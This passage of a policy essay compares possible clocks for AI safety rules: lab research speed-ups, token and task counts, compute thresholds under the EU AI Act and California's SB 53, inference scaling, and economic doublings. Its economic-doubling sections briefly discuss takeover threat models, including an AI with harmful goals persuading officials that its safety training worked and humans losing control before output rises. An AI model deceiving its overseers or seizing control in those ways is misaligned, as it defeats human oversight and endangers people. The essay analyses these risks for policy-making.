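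| 0.5 | 1.67 times faster | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times faster | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times faster | 3.7 |

Greenblatt did not believe that Anthropic had reached 4. The essay's best guess for that time was about 1.55, which by the same formula makes progress only 18% faster. Anthropic, using its own conversion, estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If "uplift" meant serial labour acceleration, the required figure would be about 40, far above Greenblatt's 5.3 and the 8 or so that Greenblatt attributes to the AI Futures Project's model.

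### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Seven months later, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Cotra reversed the calculation to estimate how much faster the staff must have become.

Capability, measured as effective compute, is training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms and designs. If multipliers supply a share *s* of normal progress and account for the whole speed-up, they must grow 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as normal to double the rate of progress. That is 2.5 times if their share is two thirds and 3 times if it is a half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

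The next step uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, the same type of formula as Greenblatt's, but with equal weight on labour and experiment compute. Each then has an exponent of one half. If compute stays on its old path, the growth of multipliers rises with the square root of the labour speed-up, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the result:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9

This gives a range of four- to ninefold, but only at the moment progress starts to accelerate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Hiring used to make up for this, but it continues at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at its doubled speed. After several months, the necessary speed-up reaches Cotra's rough figure of ten.

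Cotra's and Greenblatt's estimates are closer than the figures of 10 and 5.3 suggest. If multipliers have to grow 2.5 times faster, Cotra's equal weights give a labour speed-up of 6.3 and Greenblatt's weights give 5.3. Most of the rest of the gap between 10 and 5.3 comes from Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt deliberately leaves out. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling.

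Separate evidence comes from Anthropic staff, who have said informally that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But Greenblatt complained about this kind of report in April, when nobody could say what the staff had been asked. The report also shows why serial labour acceleration would be hard to write into law. The measure depends on how managers would feel about a trade that nobody can offer them, which an inspector cannot observe.

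### Waiting for experiments, tools and people

A model that thinks faster still has to wait for other things. Suppose a job takes ten hours of thought at human speed and ten hours of running an experiment. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11 hours instead of 20. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 10.1 hours, so the second speedup saves less than an hour.

If better algorithms depend on large experiments, extra thinking may eventually stop helping. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself ever faster without more hardware. How soon extra thinking stops helping depends on how well labour can replace compute, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses as the elasticity of substitution.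 Replacing one with the other is fairly easy if this number is above 1, but progress requires both if it is below 1. Greenblatt's and Cotra's formulas assume it is exactly 1.

The assumption matters most when the speed-up is large. With equal weights, a fixed supply of experiment compute and an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who work *L* times faster improve algorithms 2*L*/(*L* + 1) times faster. A tenfold labour speed-up gives 1.8, compared with 3.2 in Cotra's version, and no labour speed-up reaches 2, so faster staff alone could never double overall progress. If METR is right that progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI help, labour and compute probably replace each other more easily than this, at least so far. METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter.

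People are another bottleneck, because OpenAI's staff still choose priorities and judge which results to pursue. In its September report, OpenAI expects overall progress to fall short of its measures of agent activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

All this is a serious objection to using model time as a measure of AI progress. It is a weaker objection to using model time in a rule about how much unreviewed work an agent may do. An agent that waits ten hours for an experiment takes no steps in that time, so a clock that counts its steps hardly moves, and the next review comes later. The conversion to calendar time does need correcting. The figure of 130 million tokens in 15 days assumes that the model never stops writing, so it is an upper limit for one copy at that speed.

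### Counting tasks instead of tokens

Tokens are a poor unit of work because models differ so much in how many they use. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding tests with a fifth of the tokens. If a rule required a review after every million tokens, Opus 5 would face five reviews for work on which Astra faced one.

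No fixed exchange rate would solve this, because the ratio also changes with the type of work. Astra used a third as many tokens as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tests, but only about 10% fewer on a broader set. The ratio also changes with updates. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days and used 10% to 30% more output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A token limit would also affect companies unequally. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November, all the models that used the fewest tokens for their level of performance came from OpenAI, except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models also increasingly reason without writing it down, so counting visible tokens understates how much thinking they do.

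Lines of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. The company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if all the code were as useful as before, the rest of the job might not have sped up. If coding and everything else carry equal weight, the square-root rule gives an overall speed-up of only about 2.8 times.

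Defenders of model time can reply that a rule could count tasks, measuring each by the hours a skilled person would need for it. The model's tokens and speed would not affect the total. An agent that finished ten four-hour tasks would have used up a 40-hour allowance, whether it took a week or an afternoon.

OpenAI already measures agents in roughly this way in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varies widely by task. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. A company that knows such figures can estimate how much finished work a group of agents will deliver. It can't estimate this from token counts, because a failed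 attempt may use as many tokens as a successful one.

Failed attempts are a problem for task counts too. An agent that can't finish a job may still delete files or change settings while it tries, so a rule meant to limit unchecked activity would have to count tasks attempted as well as tasks completed. Someone also has to estimate how long each task would take a person. For a standard set of tests, experts can do the tasks and record their times. This is harder for an agent's everyday work, which may include jobs that no person has ever done, and a developer that made its own estimates could postpone a review by making them low. An auditor could check a sample of the estimates, but that would take some human working time.

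## The case for training compute

Counting tasks requires someone to judge how long each task would take a person, but counting arithmetic doesn't. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 a second, so a run of 10^25 operations takes

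10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. The company has to obtain the chips, power them and reserve them for the month, so it can work out the total before the model exists. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, expect developers to know in advance that they will cross the compute threshold, because training takes so much planning.

For years, the total compute used to train a model also predicted its abilities fairly well. Researchers found "scaling laws", by which a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developer adds compute and data. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could therefore roughly forecast the abilities of the next model, find the companies building it by tracking scarce chips and electricity, and leave everyone else alone.

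A rule stated in compute also adjusts automatically to the pace of AI development. If companies scale up twice as fast, a period defined as a fourfold rise in training compute ends in half the time. If a chip shortage stops them from scaling up, the period pauses until scaling resumes.

### How long a fourfold rise takes

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a fourfold rise takes

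ln 4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.86 years,

or a little over 10 months. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would take 18 months, and if it sped up to tenfold, about 7. The drafter doesn't have to guess which of these will happen.

The real clock would move less smoothly than the formula implies, because it records the largest training run so far and so stands still between record runs, then jumps. One run five times as large as the previous record would end the whole period at once. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose their compute totals, and often have only estimates.

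Worse, the clock can stall while AI keeps improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. The fivefold figure is an average over several years, so the fourfold rise required by a rule that relied on it could have taken much longer than 10 months.

### The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

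Current laws use compute only to trigger duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties, including a deadline for notifying the Commission. A company can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

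The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law applies as soon as a developer starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, before the model is finished. Most of the heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

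The company with 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach California's threshold. At fivefold growth a year, the industry's largest training runs would cover the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 17 months.

### Adding better algorithms to the count

Effective compute allows for the better algorithms and data that a plain count ignores. Tom Davidson's framework for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines it for the largest training run as

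effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means how many operations with old methods one operation with current methods is worth. FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of the hardware. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add:

*g*(effective compute) = *g*(software) + *g*(FLOP per dollar) + *g*(dollars spent)

Growth rates add when they are expressed on a logarithmic scale, such as in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. In Epoch AI's trends, spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. The sum is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or fivefold growth a year, which matches the measured growth in training compute.

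Software progress is much harder to measure. The best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Across that range, a clock that combines software progress with fivefold growth in compute would run at very different speeds.

| What the rule counts | Growth per year | Time for a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 5-fold | 10.3 months |
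| Effective compute, software improving 2-fold a year | 10-fold | 7.2 months |
| Effective compute, software improving 10-fold a year | 50-fold | 4.3 months |
| Effective compute, software improving 50-fold a year | 250-fold | 3.0 months |

Davidson uses the unit to forecast, and it works well for this because the increase in compute needed and the rate of growth can be estimated separately. His best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so this increase takes eight years. Once he lets AI speed up research and allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median falls to about three years. But Davidson thinks the increase needed could be anything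 from one to eight orders of magnitude. That range is acceptable in a forecast but far too wide for setting a deadline.

There may be no single correct figure for software efficiency. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If a regulator published a single conversion factor, it would be wrong for most model sizes. Companies also differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, and they keep many details secret.

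### Reasoning training and distillation

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers. Developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason at length before it replies. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained this way, was probably built on GPT-4o. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

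If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by a tenth in about three weeks. So a clock that counts operations would have recorded three weeks of ordinary growth while the science score rose by 29 points. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think longer when answering, but the reasoning training made the longer thinking useful.

Regulators can't fix this by giving reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight, because the value of an operation depends on the base model and on how much reinforcement learning the model has already had. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 10^26 operations for training after pretraining without improving greatly.

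Distillation causes a different problem, because a small "student" model trained to imitate a large "teacher" gets much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a company matched that result with a teacher trained on 10^26 operations, the student would need only 3 × 10^24, well below both legal thresholds.

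If a rule added the teacher model's compute to the student's, a tiny model with a high-compute teacher might count as a frontier model. Developers also use models to write training data and to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Epoch AI found that the rules left out the compute used to build the grading models, known as reward models.

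### Compute spent while answering

Reasoning models can also improve after training ends. A user can let the model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. This is called inference scaling, because inference means running a model as opposed to training it. Ord's summary of the evidence is that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. An earlier version of the analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

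effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Take a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^27. If ten times the inference is worth only three times the pretraining, the result is still nearly 10^26. The model would be far above the EU threshold in ability and still below it in law.

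Real models can't always use that much extra compute. With many methods, more thinking eventually stops helping, and the gains are largest for problems such as mathematics, where the model or its user can check the answer. Cost is another limit. A company that uses a hundred times as much compute on each answer can produce only a hundredth as many answers with the same hardware. But someone who wants help with a single attack doesn't need to serve millions of customers, and may be willing to pay for one very expensive answer.

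Some models already perform better than their training compute would suggest. Caparelli Piochi reports in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of o1. The same work notes that an AI agent can make hundreds of model calls on one job, each with long reasoning, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget users can set and run danger tests at that budget.

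Inference compute is hard to add to the legal total because it depends on what each user does with the model, whereas training compute is a property of the model itself. Ord argues in an earlier essay that a threshold covering both would regulate dangerous uses as well as dangerous objects, and the same model could be above it one day and below it the next. Inference capacity is also growing quickly. In a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

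Inference does count in one important case. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and within 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, the thinking would take place during training, and the compute clock would start moving again. But a developer could then do this work in secret, because the Act's threshold requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market.

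### Scaffolds, tools and restricted data

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) groups inference scaling with other "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model. "Systems gains" come from what developers build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or a scaffold (software that splits a job into steps and passes the results between several copies of the model). "Asset gains" come from things the original developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

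Google DeepMind's Big Sleep is an example of a systems gain. It gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Tools like these add nothing to a model's training compute, and people with no connection to its developer can build them months after its release. Anyone can copy a good scaffold once it is published, whereas repeating a large training run still costs a great deal.

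Asset gains are harder to assess because few outsiders can see the assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take more than four years.

They also consider the objection that base models still limit what a scaffold can do. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that cheap models are improving too, so more people can reach dangerous results even if the best results still require a frontier model. This argument is convincing for misuse by outsiders. It matters less for an AI company's own most advanced systems, which usually combine the largest base models with the best scaffolds.

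### What falling prices do to a fixed threshold

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

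These are the prices of running models, and they partly reflect competition between companies, so a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean a 13-fold fall in training compute. Falling prices matter to a threshold because they make inference scaling affordable. Suppose a model below the threshold can do a dangerous job, but only with $1 million of inference. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the job costs $77,000 after one year and about $5,900 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the job costs $40,000 after two. The model's training compute and legal status stay the same, but many more people can pay for the job. The fall may slow, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score drops 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

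Training a model to a given capability also takes less compute as software improves. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a year's time, and soon afterwards a new model could have it without crossing the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved every eight months. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take 27 months. At the rate estimated in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would take less than seven.

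At the same time, companies keep making their training runs larger, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Models below the threshold also gain abilities that only covered models used to have.

Changing the threshold can solve only one of these problems. To keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, regulators would have to lower it about tenfold a year, based on Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of software progress. After three years the EU's threshold would be 10^22, and many small developers would have to comply. To keep covering only the largest few models, regulators would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and hardware, but it doesn't settle which aim should come first.

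### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter, followed by capability tests. A first filter only has to pick out the models that most need testing, at low cost and preferably before they are trained, so it doesn't have to measure danger accurately. Epoch AI adds that auditors can check a training run's compute afterwards, and that the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most.

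Inference scaling doesn't overturn this argument, because large models benefit from it too. If it lets a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27, it may improve the 10^27 model by a similar amount and keep it ahead. Ord's position softened during 2025. The February essay warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", while the October report concluded that it complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean that regulators should abandon them. Pretraining may also have more room to improve models than either assumed, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

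A filter needs later checks to correct its errors. The EU can correct them in both directions, because companies can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, though it must first find them. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs a cutoff to decide where to look. California has less room to correct a mistake. Below 10^26 operations, SB 53 only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents, and Ord notes that the state could not switch to a capability threshold under the current law.

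Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, but officials would then have to decide which kinds of training count, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

The filter argument supports using compute to trigger closer inspection, but it gives little support for using compute to set the time between inspections. A filter works as long as the most dangerous models tend to be above the threshold, even if nobody knows how dangerous each one is. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold rise in compute also depends on each fourfold rise bringing a similar amount of change. But the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would have used up only about 7% of such a period.

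## The case for economic doublings

A count of training compute stops when training ends, but much of what matters happens later, when people put the model to work. Economic output captures some of this. If AI designs better batteries or answers customers' calls, the results eventually add to what the world produces, whichever chips or algorithms made them possible. An economic clock counts how many times output has doubled. At a steady annual growth rate *g*, one doubling takes

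ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

World output doubles in about 2.6 years at 30% annual growth but takes about 23 years at 3%. Few regulators would wait 23 years, so a rule would need a smaller step. If developers had to renew their safety frameworks whenever world output rose by 10%, they would renew them every 3.2 years at 3% growth and about every 4.4 months at 30%.

### Hanson's growth eras

The best-known argument for counting in doublings comes from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates rely on population, which is a workable proxy because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Hanson's preferred model has three eras of steady growth and fits the data well.

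| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

The industrial economy is heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, output was still doubling about every 15 years, because the change from farming to industry has been gradual.

The eras are similar in length when measured in doublings of the economy, even though hunting lasted about two million years and farming less than seven thousand. Hanson suggests this may be because a faster way of growing only becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size. The date of the next change would then depend on how far output had grown, not on how many years had passed.

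Hanson has also used doublings to forecast AI. He once estimated that ordinary AI research would need about three centuries to reach human level, or 20 economic doublings at 15 years each. If the economy sped up to one doubling a month with ten still to go, those ten would take ten months. The three-century estimate now looks badly wrong. The reasoning also assumes that AI advances in step with innovation in general, but recently it has advanced much faster. Hanson still thinks AI mostly changes when things happen. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. If so, a clock that speeds up with the economy would suit those worries well.

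In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson estimated that growth had sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and expected a similar jump to make output double in a week to a month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks and three months. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson gives a closer range, a few weeks to a few months, and expects the jump within about ten more doublings, or 150 years.

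This is a lot to conclude from two completed eras. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, compared with seven times for the farming economy, so Hanson described the next jump as seemingly overdue, but a regulator could not set a date on that basis.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used doublings to define a "slow takeoff", a gradual arrival of very powerful AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this definition at length.

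Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Suppose growth is 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, and then reaches 100%. In the first four years output rises by a factor of

1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 2.57,

so the takeoff is slow. If growth is 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% before it reaches 100%, output rises by only 23% in those four years, and the takeoff is fast.

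People living through a "slow" takeoff would probably not call it slow. Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If each doubling after the four-year one takes half as long as the one before, output doubles again in two years and then in one, so the world economy quadruples in the three years after the four-year doubling. New York's RAISE Act will have taken half that long to go from the legislature's first vote to taking effect.

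### What output adds up

The strongest argument for an economic clock is that output reflects what AI is doing in the world, while compute and test scores only suggest what it might do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Those two models would not have raised economic output until somebody got useful work from them.

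Many disagreements about AI risk also concern AI's effects on the world. Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that people who expect human-level AI soon but worry little about it often expect it to transform the world very slowly. Someone who expects a faster transformation could agree with them about next year's test scores and still want very different laws. Cotra treats world output as one important measure of takeoff speed, alongside progress in physical technologies such as batteries and robots.

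Output also reflects society's power to respond, since the economy that builds data centres also funds inspectors, secure test facilities and defensive software. Christiano considers output a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. If a danger grew only as fast as the economy, the resources for dealing with it could grow at the same rate, and a fixed number of doublings would bring roughly the same change in risk. But the money may not go to protection. In Hanson's own picture of a machine economy, fast machine minds take over key positions and push aside slow human committees and regulators.

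A company would find it almost impossible to manipulate world output. Hanson also expects output to grow smoothly, because the world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made. He observes that from 1950 to 2003 no particular technology had much visible effect on world growth. That smoothness is worrying in a clock, because computers spread through offices and homes in those years, and AI might also spread a long way before the growth figures changed.

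Whether AI will eventually make output grow much faster is itself uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its highest earlier level by more than 30%, so that recovery from a crash doesn't count. In one of their models, growth passes 30% if the cost of building an AI system that can replace a worker is at most

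*s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. If they save a fifth, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate of the cost, based on the computing power of a human brain, is also $15,000, so an ordinary saving rate would be just enough.

However, some parts of the economy may resist automation and hold back the rest, just as slow experiments hold back a fast researcher. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can't make cheaper, and always buy these and other things in the same proportions. They could buy 1.8 times as much overall if AI made the other things ten times cheaper, and only 2.0 times as much if it made them ten thousand times cheaper, so the economic clock would hardly move between those two points.

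Regulation can also slow the clock. A ban on AI in hospitals and banks would reduce growth, but AI companies could still use their best models in their own research. Any duty timed in economic doublings would take effect later, even though the technology had not slowed down.

### Losing control before output moves

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objects that the economy may speed up too late to be useful. He thinks the most important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

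To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs a million dollars a day would be too expensive for nearly all jobs, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that wanted to take power. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so the wider economy would benefit little from them. An AI system with harmful goals might at first only need to convince officials that its safety training had worked, and many respected people might already be telling them so.

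Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, and by 1700 European powers dominated the world's oceans. In his reading, growth in world output didn't speed up much until around 1850. One critic replied that growth had already sped up by then. World population grew by about 0.09% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.18% from 1500 to 1700, which cut its doubling time from about 770 years to 385. In Britain the doubling time fell from about 495 years to 178. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output. Regulators who used the clock would do well to watch those countries first.

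Yudkowsky expects even less warning. He thinks growth could stay at around 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone, because regulation and slow institutions keep useful inventions out of the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval and production still take months. A system able to build its own advanced machinery could get around those obstacles all at once.

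Christiano answers that people can usually build a worse version of a technology first, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as much effect. The worse version would therefore change the economy before the better one existed. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception. He has also argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could put each version to use before a much better one replaced it.

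If powerful AI arrives soon, improves itself through software alone, and nobody deliberately slows it down, Ryan Greenblatt doesn't expect the world economy to grow by, say, 25% a year before AI is far beyond human ability. If AI also has to improve chips and energy supplies, Greenblatt expects more delay and more economic effect along the way. New factories and power stations show up in output figures, whereas a better algorithm inside one company may not.

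These replies make an economic warning plausible, but a safety rule needs a reliable one. Christiano, who proposed the test, originally gave a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by his definition, and later raised this to 40% or 50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, but even in those cases the four-year doubling would not come first.

### A small sector that grows very fast

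Christiano gave the higher figure in reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argues that AI could advance gradually for years with little effect on total output, because it starts as a very small part of the economy. By the time AI is large enough to matter, it may be growing so fast that output doubles within a year.

His reply included a simple sum. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is just human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output, *a*, is multiplied by *r* each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

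1 + *ra* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1 ÷ (*r* − 2).

Christiano worked this out for AI output that triples every year. Other growth rates give very different results.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 times human output | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | equal to human output | 1.98-fold | On the boundary |
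| 4.6-fold | 0.38 times human output | 1.38-fold | Fast |

With threefold growth, even slight growth in human output would make the takeoff slow. Christiano expects the real economy to grow more slowly than this calculation implies, partly because people and AI make each other more productive and partly because new computers take time to build. But he notes that companies may use most of their AI for AI research, which could speed up progress while AI still did little other work. The result could then depend on how statisticians value that research.

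### Counting the AI sector alone

Because AI is a small part of the economy, a rule could count doublings of the AI sector alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

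| What the rule counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| World output at 3% growth | 1.03-fold | 23 years |

The sector measures double fast enough to be useful for safety rules, but their doubling times differ. If a developer had to renew its safety case after every doubling, it would have about nine months if doublings were measured by chip sales and less than six if they were measured by agent capacity. In Christiano's calculation, these two growth rates fall on opposite sides of the boundary between slow and fast. That comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows whether the value of AI's work grows as fast as the capacity to run AI.

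Agent capacity may be the most useful of these measures for oversight. It includes extra copies of a model, which model time leaves out, and each copy produces work that someone may have to check. If capacity grows 4.6-fold in a year while the number of human reviewers stays the same, the share of the agents' work they can check falls to about 22% of what it was, assuming the agents are equally busy. A company that saw capacity double could hire more reviewers or restrict what agents may do without review.

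Revenue would be closer to the usual meaning of economic output, but falling prices distort it. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, customers could buy 13 times as much of the same work for the same money, and a clock based on sales would show no change.

Physical counts also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A rule based on the number of chips would have recorded only about 0.7 of a doubling.

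Narrowing the clock to AI would also remove its best feature, which is that world output includes the growth of everything society might use to protect itself. Chip sales and agent capacity mostly measure the growth of what society may need protection from.

### Figures that arrive late

Statisticians need time to measure an economy. In the United States, the first official estimate of a quarter's output comes about a month after the quarter ends, and revisions follow for years. World totals take longer because they depend on many countries' figures. A three-month delay is about 1% of the economy's doubling time at 3% annual growth, and nearly 10% at 30% growth. If the economy doubled every month, output would grow eightfold during that delay.

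Christiano's test would trigger the duty particularly late, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over. If the next doubling took two years and the figures took six months to arrive, a quarter of that time would have passed before the duty began.

Even with centuries of data, it can be hard to tell when growth changed. Hanson fitted the same history in two ways, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The current industrial era became dominant in 1903 in one version and in 2020 in the other. Estimates of the latest doubling time also differ. Hanson uses about 15 years, but Open Philanthropy's figures give 19, with world output doubling between 2000 and 2019 to reach $74 trillion.

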